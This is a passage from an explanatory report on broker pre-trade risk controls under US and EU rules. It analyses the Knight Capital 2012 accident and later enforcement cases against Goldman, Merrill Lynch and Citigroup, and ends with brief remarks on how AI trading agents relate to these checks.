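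The SEC called these tools useful and let exchanges add their own checks, but kept brokers responsible "in the first instance". Oak may therefore use an exchange's system to meet its duty, as long as Oak has examined the system, can monitor it directly and has sole control over its settings.

The SEC gave little explanation for preferring brokers, beyond their existing responsibility for trading under their MPIDs. The preference makes sense for credit limits, because an exchange sees only part of a client's trading and knows little about its finances. The case is much weaker for trading halts or absurd prices, which an exchange can judge at least as well as a broker.

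In one situation, the SEC did make the operator of a trading venue responsible for the checks. The proposed rule would have let orders from non-broker subscribers to alternative trading systems enter the market without any broker checking them. Nine commenters addressed this gap, and none defended it, but they disagreed on how to close it. The trading firm EWT wanted the broker that clears the subscriber's trades to be responsible. GETCO, another trading firm, wanted all subscribers to be brokers, and Nasdaq wanted the rule to bind the subscribers themselves.

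The SEC instead gave the duty to the broker that operates the system, as six commenters had recommended. One of them, the brokerage firm ITG, pointed out that the operator was the only broker in the chain between the subscriber and the system. As a result, a registered firm was responsible for checking even the orders that came from unregulated subscribers.

### How the EU treats clients who pass on their access

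European Union law calls both direct market access and sponsored access "direct electronic access", or DEA. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets the main requirements. As in the United States, clients' orders must always pass through pre-trade checks controlled by the firm that provides access. The provider may use its own tools, a third party's or the exchange's, but only the provider may set or change the limits. Limits for sponsored access must be as strict as those for direct market access.

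The regulation also expressly covers clients who pass their access on to their own clients, which it calls "sub-delegation". According to the trade publication Markets Media, sub-delegation lets brokers that are too small to join every EU trading venue offer their clients those markets without the cost and complexity of multiple memberships.

Take a bank that gives access to a broker, which passes it on to a hedge fund. The European Commission requires three things of the bank:

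- It must be able to tell the fund's orders apart from those of the broker's other clients, but it does not have to know who the fund is.
- Before giving the broker access, it must make sure that the broker vets its own clients at least as thoroughly as the regulation requires the bank to vet the broker. This covers a client's ownership, trading strategies, systems, past trading, expected volume and finances, and its disciplinary history where available.
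- Every year it must reassess the broker's systems and controls, taking into account whether the broker has said that it intends to pass on its access.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 19.7.2016* (2016), the same regulation before it received its number, explains that an investment firm must always know which algorithms, traders or clients are responsible for its orders so that it can effectively withdraw some or all of them in an emergency. If the bank can tell the fund's orders from the rest, it can stop them without cutting off the broker's other clients. Oak could not do this if it saw only Birch's combined trading.

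The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, confirmed in *Suitability checks and controls of DEA provider* (2017) that the bank is responsible for the hedge fund's access as well as the broker's. The bank should also require the broker to give it access to information about the fund's trading, so that the bank can pass the information to the trading venue's regulator. The bank must not provide the service unless the regulator can obtain all the information it needs. The fund can therefore stay anonymous to the bank in daily trading, but not if a regulator investigates.

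The EU and US rules let the gatekeeper rely on other firms for different things. Under the EU regulation, the broker vets the hedge fund but cannot take over the bank's pre-trade checks. The bank's knowledge of the fund is therefore second-hand, though its automated checks still apply to every order the fund sends. The EU's article on sub-delegation sets a standard for this vetting but does not mention a license. The SEC's rule lets a registered client broker take over some of the checks.

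The EU regulation is less clear about longer chains. Its articles on direct electronic access set no maximum number of steps. Read literally, they require the broker to vet the hedge fund but do not say that the broker must make sure the fund vets anyone it passes the access to. ESMA's *Final report on algorithmic trading* (2021) describes the standard slightly differently, as vetting equivalent to the access provider's own. This could include making sure the fund vets others. On either reading, the bank must check every order that uses its access, however many firms have handled it.

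It is hard to say how well these provisions work because there is little information about how often anyone uses them. ESMA counted 87 notifications that firms providing direct electronic access had sent to their home regulators. But these firms did not have to report how many clients they had or whether they allowed sub-delegation, and few regulators asked. The Federation of European Securities Exchanges told ESMA that its members could not comment on whether sub-delegation was common because trading venues did not have the information (FESE, 2021).

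ESMA originally proposed applying its algorithmic trading rules to everyone who traded by algorithm through direct electronic access, including clients that were not licensed investment firms. Respondents generally preferred to treat the access provider as a "safety portal", so that clients trading only for themselves could have lighter duties. ESMA dropped the proposal for unlicensed clients in 2021, partly because of the duties providers already had. This makes the provider's checks more important, since they may be the only effective control on orders from a client with few duties of its own.

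In February 2026, ESMA issued a non-binding briefing for national regulators on areas where their supervision of algorithmic trading had diverged, including pre-trade checks and outsourcing. A note by the law firm Linklaters, *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*, lists responsibility in a chain of firms among the briefing's subjects.

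## What went wrong at Knight Capital in 2012?

Knight Capital, a broker based in Jersey City, handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares in 2011 and 2012. On the morning of August 1, 2012, a fault in its order router, the program that sends orders to exchanges, caused the firm to buy and sell billions of dollars of shares that neither it nor its clients wanted. Knight lost more than $460 million. The most detailed public account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the October 16 order that settled the agency's case. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings, so they were never tested at a hearing.

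Knight was the gatekeeper for these orders. They came from other brokers with retail customers, but they went to the market through Knight's own access, and all the failures in handling them occurred inside Knight.

### Old code on one server of eight

The router, called SMARS, received "parent" orders from other parts of Knight's system and sent out smaller "child" orders to fill them. A parent order to buy 1,000 shares might become child orders for 600 shares on one exchange and 400 on another.

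Knight stopped using Power Peg, one of the router's functions, in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where it could still run. Power Peg had relied on a counter that added up the shares traded for each parent order and stopped the child orders once the parent was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's sequence, to use it in another application, and did not retest Power Peg. The move disabled the counter within Power Peg, so the old code would keep sending orders indefinitely if activated, though nothing activated it for seven years.

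The New York Stock Exchange then announced a program for retail investors' orders, to start on August 1, 2012, and Knight wrote code for SMARS so that its clients could take part. The programmers reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. This would have been harmless if the new code had replaced the old on every server, because "yes" would have activated only the new function.

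Knight installed the new code in stages from July 27, and a technician failed to copy it to one of the eight SMARS servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring it. As a result, the same flag activated different code on the eighth server than on the other seven.

Signs of this appeared before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. on August 1. From about 8:01, some orders meant for pre-market trading caused an internal system to send automatic e-mails that mentioned SMARS and an error, "Power Peg disabled". A group of Knight's staff received 97 of these e-mails before the opening, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them as they arrived.

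The SEC argued that Knight could have prevented the event by monitoring the e-mails. It probably could have, but that is much easier to see afterwards. John Allspaw, a web operations engineer, examined the SEC's order line by line in Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013). He asked whether the recipients trusted such e-mails, and whether the e-mails gave an engineer enough information to act. The SEC did not address either question.

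### From 212 orders to 4 million trades

When trading began, the seven updated servers handled their orders correctly. On the eighth, each order with the flag set activated Power Peg, which went through the same loop again and again:

1. Power Peg sent a child order to a trading venue.
2. The child order traded, and the venue reported the trade to Knight.
3. Without a working counter, Power Peg took no account of the trade.
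4. It sent another child order for the same parent.

A different part of Knight's system did record that the parent orders were complete, but it did not pass this information to SMARS.

Power Peg processed 212 small parent orders. In about 45 minutes, SMARS sent millions of child orders, which led to over 4 million executions, or completed trades, covering more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. (Some accounts report 4 million orders, but the SEC gives that figure for executions.) Each parent order produced an average of about 19,000 trades, totaling about 1.9 million shares. The average trade was for only about 100 shares, so a size check on single orders would not have flagged anything unusual.

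By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion more than it had sold in 80 stocks. In the other 74, it had a net short position of about $3.15 billion in shares it would have to buy back.

### Why nobody stopped it sooner

The exchange's chief executive said it had contacted Knight about the problem "within minutes" of the opening, as Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced reported that week. Some of Knight's own employees also sent alarmed messages to managers. But the trading went on for more than half an hour, which baffled traders at other firms because firms like Knight normally have a command that halts trading at once.

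Knight's technology staff searched for the cause while the router stayed connected to the market. Gulf News' *Knight Group trading loss linked to old software*, citing two unnamed people, reported that the staff went through eight sets of software before finding it. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for handling a serious incident, and said the firm's staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

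In one attempted repair, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. This made things worse because Power Peg was still on those servers, and new orders with the flag set now activated it there too.

Going back to the last working version of the software was reasonable. The trouble had begun on the new version's first day, and Kitchen Soap points out that a rollback is a normal response to that. But the faulty server was the only one that did not have the new software. An automatic limit on Knight's orders would have worked even while the staff were wrong about the cause.

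It isn't clear who stopped the router. The SEC's order refers only to the time when Knight stopped sending the orders. According to a press report excerpted on the discussion site Slashdot, again based on unnamed people, the exchange called Knight at about 9:35 and several more times before deciding to shut it off. If that is right, the exchange acted as a slow backup.

*Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) uses Knight as an example of the accidents that automated markets are prone to. It draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and are "tightly coupled", meaning that one part's output feeds straight into the next and people have little time to intervene. Much of this fits Knight, where a change from 2005, a reused flag and a missed server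 were each harmless alone.

The shortage of time is only part of the explanation, because forty-five minutes is long enough for a person to disconnect a router. Knight's staff spent that time trying to diagnose the fault, and they had no instructions to disconnect first and investigate later. But even a prompt decision would have been expensive. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that pace, stopping the router after five minutes would still have left the firm with about $740 million of them.

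*Exchanges Bank on ‘Kill Switches’ to Prevent Future Trading Knightmares* (Flanagan, 2012) reported that December that exchanges had begun planning "kill switches" that could cut off a firm's orders. IEEE Spectrum's *“Knuckleheads” in IT Responsible for Errant Trading, Knight Capital CEO Claims* reported that Knight's chief executive, Thomas Joyce, objected that a switch at the market might halt all of a firm's trading when only one area was at fault. That would be costly for Knight, which handled a tenth of US share trading, while SMARS accounted for only about 1% of the market. His objection is a good reason to set separate limits on each system, but a less convincing defense of having had no effective switch at all.

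### Where Knight's checks were

Knight checked orders for errors in the system clients used to send them, in its internal order management system and in the system that filled some orders inside the firm. All of these checks came before SMARS. The 212 parent orders were genuine, so there was no error for them to catch, and the multiplication happened afterwards in SMARS.

The case therefore supports putting a check at the last point before the market, after every program that can create or change an order. It is not evidence about sponsored access, because Knight would have had the same accident even if all its clients had been careful.

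Knight had three safeguards at or after the router that might have limited the damage, but it lacked a fourth that would have been more useful than any of them.

### The 9.5% price limit

Knight capped the price of each parent order, and therefore of its child orders, at 9.5% beyond the best price quoted when SMARS received the order. If the lowest asking price for a share was $20.00, a buy order could go no higher than $21.90.

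The cap did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction, in which an exchange sets the day's first price. The SEC found that the 212 orders were of this kind.

The cap would not have prevented the loss even if it had applied. The SEC found that in 37 of the 154 stocks, Knight dominated trading and the price moved by more than 10%. In most of the others, the orders would probably have stayed within the limit. The problem was also repeated orders, and a price limit does not restrict how many times a program can buy at an acceptable price.

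### The $2 million account limit

Knight's systems put trades that came back from the market without matching an unfilled order into a temporary account, the "33 Account", and the surplus trades from Power Peg ended up there. Knight had given the account a gross position limit of $2 million, meaning that purchases and short sales both counted toward the total instead of canceling out.

Knight had not connected the account to any automated control on the firm's overall exposure, so nothing happened when the account passed its limit. The firm also had no automated capital threshold for its trading as a whole. Some trading groups had position limits, but these ignored open orders, an approach the SEC had rejected when Goldman Sachs proposed it in 2010. Knight could have automated such controls, since it already had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies of one trading group when they exceeded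 set limits on profit and loss.

A working limit could have kept Knight's positions far smaller. In 45 minutes, the router built up $3.5 billion in long positions and $3.15 billion in short positions, a total of $6.65 billion. On average, it made roughly 1,480 executions and added almost $2.5 million to the position every second. At that pace, the 33 Account would have reached its $2 million limit in less than a second, and it ended up at more than 3,000 times that limit.

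This estimate assumes an even pace and uses only the final positions, so it leaves out any shares that Knight bought and then sold during the 45 minutes. The real pace was uneven. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues described an analysis in which trading volume on the New York exchange was 12% above the previous week's average in the first minute, 116% above it by the third, and highest at 9:58. If Knight's positions grew at a tenth of the average rate at first, they would have reached a $2 million limit in about eight seconds.

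It may also have been too low to use as a trigger for stopping the whole firm. The account collected stray positions from several sources at a very large broker, and an automatic halt at $2 million could have interrupted legitimate trading. The SEC's main criticism was that Knight had not linked the account to a firm-wide threshold, which would presumably have been much higher. But the threshold would not have had to be strict to help:

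| Hypothetical threshold | Time to reach it at the average pace | Knight's loss, in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 0.8 seconds | $0.14 million |
| $100 million | 41 seconds | $7 million |
| $500 million | 3 minutes 23 seconds | $35 million |
| $1 billion | 6 minutes 46 seconds | $69 million |

The last column assumes that a smaller position would have lost the same share of its value as the real one, about 7%. Even a $1 billion limit would have prevented roughly 85% of Knight's loss. A broker can therefore choose its threshold fairly badly and still get most of the benefit, as long as the threshold automatically blocks orders.

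### The monitoring screen

Knight's main risk-monitoring tool, a program called PMON, displayed positions after trades had taken place and could not block orders. It sent no automatic alerts and did not show each account's limits, so the person watching had to know the limits to recognize that an account had exceeded one. In heavy trading, the display fell behind and became inaccurate.

Senior staff saw a large position building up in the 33 Account when the market opened. But the account mixed positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from, however closely they watched.

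### The missing comparison

The SEC said Knight should have had a way to monitor what came out of SMARS, such as a control that compares the orders leaving the router with the orders entering it. For a parent order of 300 shares, such a control would add up the child orders that have traded or are still open. Once they total 300 shares, it would reject any further child order for that parent.

This check would have stopped Power Peg at the first surplus order. Most other limits require the broker to judge where to set them, but here the parent order sets the limit. The control has to be separate from the program it checks, because Power Peg's own counter once did much the same job and stopped working when Knight changed the surrounding code.

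The rule does not mention this kind of comparison, but the SEC treated it as one way to meet the general duty to block erroneous orders. The SEC held that Knight needed this or a similar control immediately before its orders reached the market.

Knight's regulatory checks also failed. Many of the child orders were short sales, but Knight did not mark them as short or locate shares to borrow. The number of violations grew with the number of orders.

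### Who bore the loss

In 75 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than 20% of trading during the 45 minutes and contributed to price changes of more than 5%. In 37 of those, it accounted for more than half of trading. Other traders got better or worse prices as a result, depending on which side of the trade they were on, and the SEC did not estimate their overall gains or losses. Knight Capital (2012) stated the next day that the orders had not harmed its clients, but that statement does not cover others who traded those shares that morning.

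Most of the trades stood. The exchange reviewed trading in 148 stocks and canceled trades in only six, according to The Trade. One of the six, Wizzard Software, rose above $14 from the previous night's close of $3.50. Measures adopted after the 2010 flash crash protected the market more than they protected Knight. The SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, said these measures had helped to limit the damage, including "circuit breakers" that halted trading in individual stocks after sharp price moves, according to a statement reported by the law firm CMS (2012).

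Two figures circulate for Knight's loss. Knight first put it at about $440 million before tax, after Goldman Sachs had agreed to buy the unwanted shares at a discount. In its third-quarter results, Knight reported $461.1 million and explained that this included related costs after August 1.

The loss nearly destroyed the firm. On August 6, investors paid $400 million for preferred stock convertible into about 267 million shares. Knight Capital said in its notice of the deal that, without the investment, the crisis of confidence and liquidity caused by the loss would have threatened its ability to keep operating. In July 2013 it combined with GETCO, a trading firm that had commented on the rule in 2010.

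The SEC fined Knight $12 million, less than 3% of the trading loss. It also censured the firm and required it to hire an independent consultant to review its controls and software procedures. This was the SEC's first case under the rule (SEC, 2013), but exchanges had already brought at least two, according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. The fine could have added little to Knight's reasons for avoiding such an accident, because the firm's own money was already at stake and that had not been enough to make it install the checks.

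### How Knight concluded that it complied

The rule had applied to Knight for more than a year. Before the first compliance date in July 2011, Knight's compliance department discussed the controls with business and technology staff, and they decided that the firm met the requirements. The SEC found that they had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended. They did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, or that PMON could not block orders.

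Later reviews had the same gap. Knight's written description of its controls was so incomplete that reviewers spent considerable time correcting it before they could begin their evaluation. Staff also disagreed about whether some review procedures required them to judge the controls or only confirm that they existed.

In March 2012 the chief executive signed the yearly certificate. It stated that Knight had "processes" for complying with the rule, not that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error and that he believed he was certifying compliance. Eight senior employees who had signed similar statements for him also believed that Knight complied. The signatures gave the SEC someone to hold responsible but did not reveal the problem, because the signers all relied on the same inadequate reviews.

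Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using data from a weekend disaster recovery test after the market opened on Monday. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system and added a step to a checklist, but did not check whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

Allspaw argues in Kitchen Soap that the SEC's job was to compare Knight's conduct with the rules, so its findings should not be mistaken for an accident investigation. Electronic trading has no separate body for such investigations, as aviation does. He also thinks that terms such as "reasonably designed" depend too much on the outcome, since the same controls had presumably seemed adequate the day before. Knight's engineers believed they had designed their systems reasonably, and a list of things they failed to do does not explain why they believed it.

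This is a fair criticism of much of the order, especially the parts about the e-mails and the second technician. WilmerHale similarly observed that the SEC had issued no formal guidance on the rule, and that some of the findings about installing and testing software resembled Regulation SCI, a separate set of requirements that the agency had only proposed.

The criticism is much weaker for capital thresholds. A reader signing as "JC" replied to Allspaw that the SEC had prescribed the necessary control years in advance: a limit at the gateway to the market that works independently of the router. Allspaw answered that the rule was far from exact, because firms would disagree about what threshold was "appropriate". They would, but Knight had no firm-wide threshold, high or low, that could stop an order. The rule had explicitly required one since November 30, 2011, eight months before the accident.

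## Has the rule worked since 2012?

Knight did not have the automated capital threshold that the rule required when it lost its money, so its case is poor evidence of how well the checks work at firms that have them. Better evidence comes from an economic study of trading after the SEC ended naked access, and from regulators' accounts of later accidents at firms where at least some checks were running. But the study measured the cost of trading, and the regulators investigated only mistakes that got through.

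### Trading costs after naked access ended

From November 30, 2011, brokers had to check their clients' orders against credit and capital thresholds before sending them to the market. In *Unfiltered market access and liquidity*, Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues (2021) found that these checks slowed orders and drove some strategies that depended on speed out of the market. They also found that trading became cheaper for the investors who remained.

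The SEC worried in 2010 that slower orders might make trading more expensive, but they can also make it less expensive by reducing market makers' losses to very fast traders. If a market maker offers 300 shares at $20.02 and news raises their value to $20.06, a fast trader who buys before the market maker can change its quote gains 4 cents a share, or $12, at the market maker's expense. Economists call this problem adverse selection, since the market maker tends to trade just when its price is wrong. The market maker protects itself by quoting worse prices to everybody.

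If a check delays the fast trader even slightly, the market maker has a better chance of updating its quote first, so it loses less and can quote better prices. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that the whole saving went to the investors who traded with market makers, as one would expect if market makers compete hard.

Some traders had predicted harm. *Market Access Rule Debated* (Flanagan, 2011) reported that Adam Afshar, who ran an automated investment firm, expected a "two-tier market" in which brokers traded faster than their customers, and thought this could cause significant damage. He was partly right, since some fast strategies did leave. But lower trading costs are hard to reconcile with significant damage to investors in general, though the firms that lost their advantage may have been hurt.

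*Unfiltered Market Access and Liquidity* is better evidence that the rule changed brokers' behavior than that it prevents accidents. If brokers had ignored the deadline, the paper would have found little new delay. But the gain came from the delay, so an equal delay without checks would presumably have had the same effect. The size of the gain is also hard to estimate because every broker with market access faced the same deadline, leaving no exempt US brokers for comparison. Any estimate depends on how well the researchers separated the effect of the new checks from that of other market changes that autumn.

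### Goldman Sachs and the one-dollar options

On August 20, 2013, Goldman Sachs sent about 16,000 mispriced orders to options exchanges in less than an hour. (An option is a contract that gives its owner the right to buy or sell something, such as shares, at a fixed price.) Goldman had just introduced software to match its own options orders with clients' orders. According to SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule*, the software tried to pair those clients with Goldman's "indications of interest", signals that a firm may be willing to trade.

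A configuration error turned contingent orders into live ones and priced them all at $1, as the SEC (2015) explained when it charged the firm. The orders went out before the market opened, and about 1.5 million contracts traded within minutes of the opening. The exchanges later canceled or repriced many of the trades under their obvious-error rules.

Goldman checked its options prices, but it accepted a much wider range before the opening than during regular hours. The SEC found that a range similar to the regular-hours one would have caught thousands of the orders. That range would probably have missed others, because some options really are worth about $1. Knight's price cap had a similar gap, since it did not cover orders meant for the opening auction.

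Goldman also had circuit breakers that blocked outgoing orders when the message rate passed a set limit. An employee lifted several of these blocks that day. The staff responsible for them did not fully understand the firm's policies on when to lift them, which made the blocks much less useful.

The SEC also found a fault in Goldman's capital threshold that was unrelated to the options accident. Goldman recalculated its use of capital only every 30 minutes and had no automatic way to stop orders if it went over the limit. For several months it also left some business units out of the calculation. At the average pace of Knight's accident, a firm could build up about $4.4 billion of unwanted positions between one calculation and the next.

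Goldman paid $7 million and neither admitted nor denied the findings.

### Merrill Lynch's very high limits

Merrill Lynch limited the size of its orders but set many of the limits too high to matter. In one example from the SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016), Merrill's limit for a single order was 5 million shares in a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, so one order could equal about 63 days of normal trading. Some trading strategies had limits as high as 25 million shares. Merrill cut those to 50,000 after the investigation began, so it is hard to believe that its business had needed the higher limits.

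The SEC counted at least 15 occasions between late 2012 and mid-2014 when Merrill's erroneous orders disrupted the market. In some cases a share price collapsed and recovered within seconds. Anadarko Petroleum and the software company Qualys each fell 99%, and Google fell nearly 3% in less than a second. A sell order that is too large for the available buyers can do this because it uses up the bids near the current price and then trades at whatever lower bids remain.

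The SEC also found that in 2013 and 2014 Merrill had violated the requirement for a yearly certificate from the chief executive. Merrill settled without admitting or denying the findings and paid $12.5 million, the highest SEC penalty under the rule at the time. ICE (2016), which owns the New York Stock Exchange, announced that six exchanges had together fined Merrill another $3 million.

The SEC listed five other cases under the rule, against Goldman, Knight, Latour Trading, Morgan Stanley and Wedbush. The penalties in those cases and Merrill's total about $43 million. That is less than half of what the SEC had expected the industry to spend complying with the rule in one year, so fines alone gave brokers little financial reason to improve their checks.

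### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

A London case shows much more clearly what checks catch and what they miss. It arose under UK rules, which also require firms to have effective controls against erroneous orders. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) traces a mistake through each of Citigroup's systems.

On May 2, 2022, a public holiday in the UK, a Citigroup trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The order form had one box for the basket's value and another for its quantity, measured in units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the quantity box. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the system prepared orders to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

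The trader did check the total before continuing. But a data feed was down, and the program used −1 in place of the index price. The box the trader looked at therefore showed −58,000,000, the expected number. Other boxes on the screen showed the true value.

Citigroup's order system then displayed 711 warnings in a single window that showed only the first 18 lines without scrolling. Some were "hard blocks", which a trader cannot override, but most were "soft blocks", and the trader overrode all of those at once without reading the full list. One soft block applied to any basket worth more than $100 million, but its message did not give the basket's value because of the missing data. The trader then clicked "OK" on a final window, which showed that about $196 billion of orders remained.

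The orders passed to a second system, whose algorithm was to sell the shares in small pieces over the rest of the day.

| What happened to the basket | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Created by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks in the order system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the second system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after selling had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
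| Never stopped by an automated control | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Automated controls stopped or suspended about 94% of the basket by value. Some of this was luck, because the seven rejections resulted from missing data and markets closed for the holiday. The algorithm's slow pace also helped. The trader canceled everything about 14 minutes after placing the order, by which time Citigroup had sold about $1.4 billion of shares.

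That was only 0.3% of the mistaken basket but 24 times what the trader had meant to sell, and Citigroup lost $48 million. An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% within five minutes. The FCA said Citigroup's sales "coincided" with the fall, but did not attribute all of it to them.

A hard block on the total value of a basket would have stopped every order before it left the first system. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had such a block since 2013, with a limit of $4 billion in 2022, but nobody had introduced one in London. Even that limit, nearly 70 times the value of the basket the trader wanted, would have worked, because errors of this kind are often so large that a loose limit catches them. For the same reason, even a $1 billion threshold would have prevented most of Knight's loss.

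Other limits were too loose even for this error. Each order in the basket could be worth up to $2 billion before a hard block stopped it, a limit Citigroup cut to $250 million three days after the accident. The second system suspended trading in a share if its price moved 15% from its level when the order began. Staff had raised that threshold from 5% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices unusually volatile, and did not review it for more than two years. On the day of the accident, the system suspended only eight orders.

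The people monitoring the trades did no better. The desk that normally watched them had handed the job to another desk because staff were on leave, and the replacement desk did not act on 284 alerts about large orders. Its staff called other trading desks and read the newswires to find out why the market was falling, unaware that their own firm was selling. A separate team used software that had filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the financial soundness of banks and large investment firms. The team e-mailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had canceled the orders.

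The PRA also criticized Citigroup for testing each software system separately without sending test orders through the whole sequence. Such tests could have revealed gaps between one system's checks and the next. Citigroup's supervisor and its own auditors had repeatedly warned it about its trading controls in general since 2018.

In an accident that year, a client asked Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, to move a holding from one bank to another. The exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff noticed the rejected purchase, split it in two and resubmitted the first part with no price limit. They did not notice the rejected sale until the market closed. The purchase pushed up the closing price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning. The exchange's check worked correctly, but rejecting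 an order can cause a new problem if the order is one half of a pair.

The two UK regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million after discounts for settling. The PRA's fine was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers whose member Tom Ogg advised the PRA.

### Why the checks let these mistakes through

Knight, Goldman and Citigroup had each already built better controls but had not applied them to every order. Knight could automatically shut down certain strategies of one trading group, and Goldman used tighter price ranges during regular hours. Citigroup had the New York basket limit, and in London it also blocked orders above 95% of a share's average daily volume if they went directly to a trading venue, but not if they went through an algorithm.

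Limits can easily become too high. When a limit blocks a legitimate order, someone will soon ask for an increase, but nobody has much reason to ask for a reduction until there is an accident. This is probably why Citigroup's pandemic setting lasted. The rule's yearly review should catch limits that have become too high, but Knight's reviewers mostly confirmed that controls existed, and Merrill kept its limits through at least a year and a half of repeated disruptions.

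Overrides have a different weakness. A soft warning works only if the person who has just made a mistake recognizes it, usually within seconds and with other work waiting. Citigroup's trader had already seen what looked like the right number, and could then dismiss hundreds of warnings with one button. A second person might have noticed the error, though at Goldman an employee who had not priced the options orders still lifted the circuit breakers.

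Hard blocks did better in the Citigroup case, stopping more than half of the basket by value without human intervention. But if brokers make every limit a hard block without setting each one carefully, they will reject large orders that clients intend to place.

### What enforcement cases cannot show

We cannot infer from these accidents how often the rule succeeds. Suppose one broker's software produces 1,000 erroneous orders over five years, and its checks block 999 of them. Another broker has no working checks but happens to produce only one erroneous order in the same period. Both would have the same record of one public accident, even though only the first has checks that work.

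If Citigroup's London desk had had the New York limit, it would have blocked the whole $444 billion basket, and the public would not have heard about it. The public knows how much the other controls blocked only because they let the rest through. Some failures of the controls also go uncounted, because an order ten times too large may pass every check and trade without moving the price, and then only the broker will know.

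The number of enforcement cases is not a good guide either. It depends on how many accidents regulators notice, how many they have the staff to investigate, and how long the investigations take. Merrill's disruptions began in 2012, but the penalty came in 2016. A year without cases could mean that firms' checks worked or that regulators had few investigators.

FINRA's examiners see a wider range of brokers, because they also visit those that have had no accident. FINRA's December 2025 oversight report still gave the market access rule its own section, 15 years after the SEC adopted the rule, which suggests that brokers continue to have trouble with it (FINRA, 2025). However, the report presents selected findings on topics that FINRA chooses for their interest to the largest number of firms, so it cannot be used to estimate what share of brokers have inadequate checks.

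A proper test would need the number of erroneous orders that brokers' systems created, the number that the checks stopped, and the number of good orders that the checks rejected. It would also need similar figures from before 2011. Brokers could collect the later numbers from their own records, but the earlier ones would be very hard to reconstruct, particularly for naked access, where many brokers did not see the orders.

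This evidence suggests that the rule ended unfiltered access and that its checks stop many large errors when brokers set them properly. The first conclusion is better supported. The second rests mostly on the logic of the checks and on cases such as Citigroup's, where the individual orders can be traced.

### A narrow change proposed in 2026

In 2026 the SEC proposed amending the market access rule, but as a side effect of a larger change. *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026) would abolish Rule 611, which prohibits trading at a worse price than another venue is quoting. The SEC argued that Rule 611 is no longer necessary because markets are now so fast and well connected. The public had until August 17 to comment.

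If Rule 611 disappears, brokers that forward stock orders to comply with it will lose their partial exemption from the market access checks. The exemption for options orders, which a separate plan covers, would stay. A broker still forwarding stock orders for an exchange would have to run the full set of checks, even if another broker had just done so. That fits the SEC's reasoning in 2010. It limited the exemption to forwarding that involved no new decision by the broker, and without Rule 611, forwarding a stock order would be more of a choice.

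The SEC proposed no change to the checks themselves. This is weak evidence that it is satisfied with them, because the proposal was about a different rule.

### When permitted orders add up to a crash

Suppose 300 brokers each have a client who decides to sell $10 million of shares in the same minute. Every order has a sensible price and is within its client's limit, so every broker correctly lets it through. Together the clients are selling $3 billion, which may be far more than buyers want at that moment. Prices fall, and programs designed to sell in a falling market add their own orders, also within their limits. Each broker can see only its own small part of the selling.

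The market access rule was never likely to prevent this kind of crash. The SEC was already working on it before the flash crash of May 2010, which sped up the work, according to Markets Media. The crash also led to a different protection, the "limit up-limit down" rule, which applies to the whole market. It requires exchanges and other venues to prevent trades outside a set price band (Goldman Sachs, 2017). If the band for a share runs from $19 to $21, no venue may let it trade at $18.50, regardless of who sent the order or how good that broker's checks were.

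A price band works without anyone knowing who is selling or why, because a price reflects everybody's orders. A trading halt has the same advantage, and it also gives people time to find out what is happening. But these measures do little for a firm that is trading by mistake at ordinary prices, as Knight was in many of its 154 stocks. A broker's limits and the market's price bands cover different dangers, so neither can replace the other.

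AI could lead firms to trade in the same direction at once more often, if their agents rely on similar models and react to the same news in similar ways. Regulators have begun to consider how such agents will affect markets. In *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, discussed their effects on trading, payments and cyber risk, and urged central banks to adapt quickly and cooperate across borders. She said, "Our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" (quoted in FStech, *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*). She also doubted that a person could realistically oversee everything an agent does.

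A lack of human oversight weakens the market access rule less than it weakens many other rules, because its checks are automatic and apply to an AI agent's orders as they do to anyone else's. The rule is much less suited to many agents that all stay within their limits. To restrict their combined trading directly, someone would have to see every firm's orders as they arrived and decide whose to refuse. A price band avoids that decision by stopping all trades outside a set price range, including those of investors who had good reasons to trade at those prices.

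## Where could AI agents be required to pass a check?

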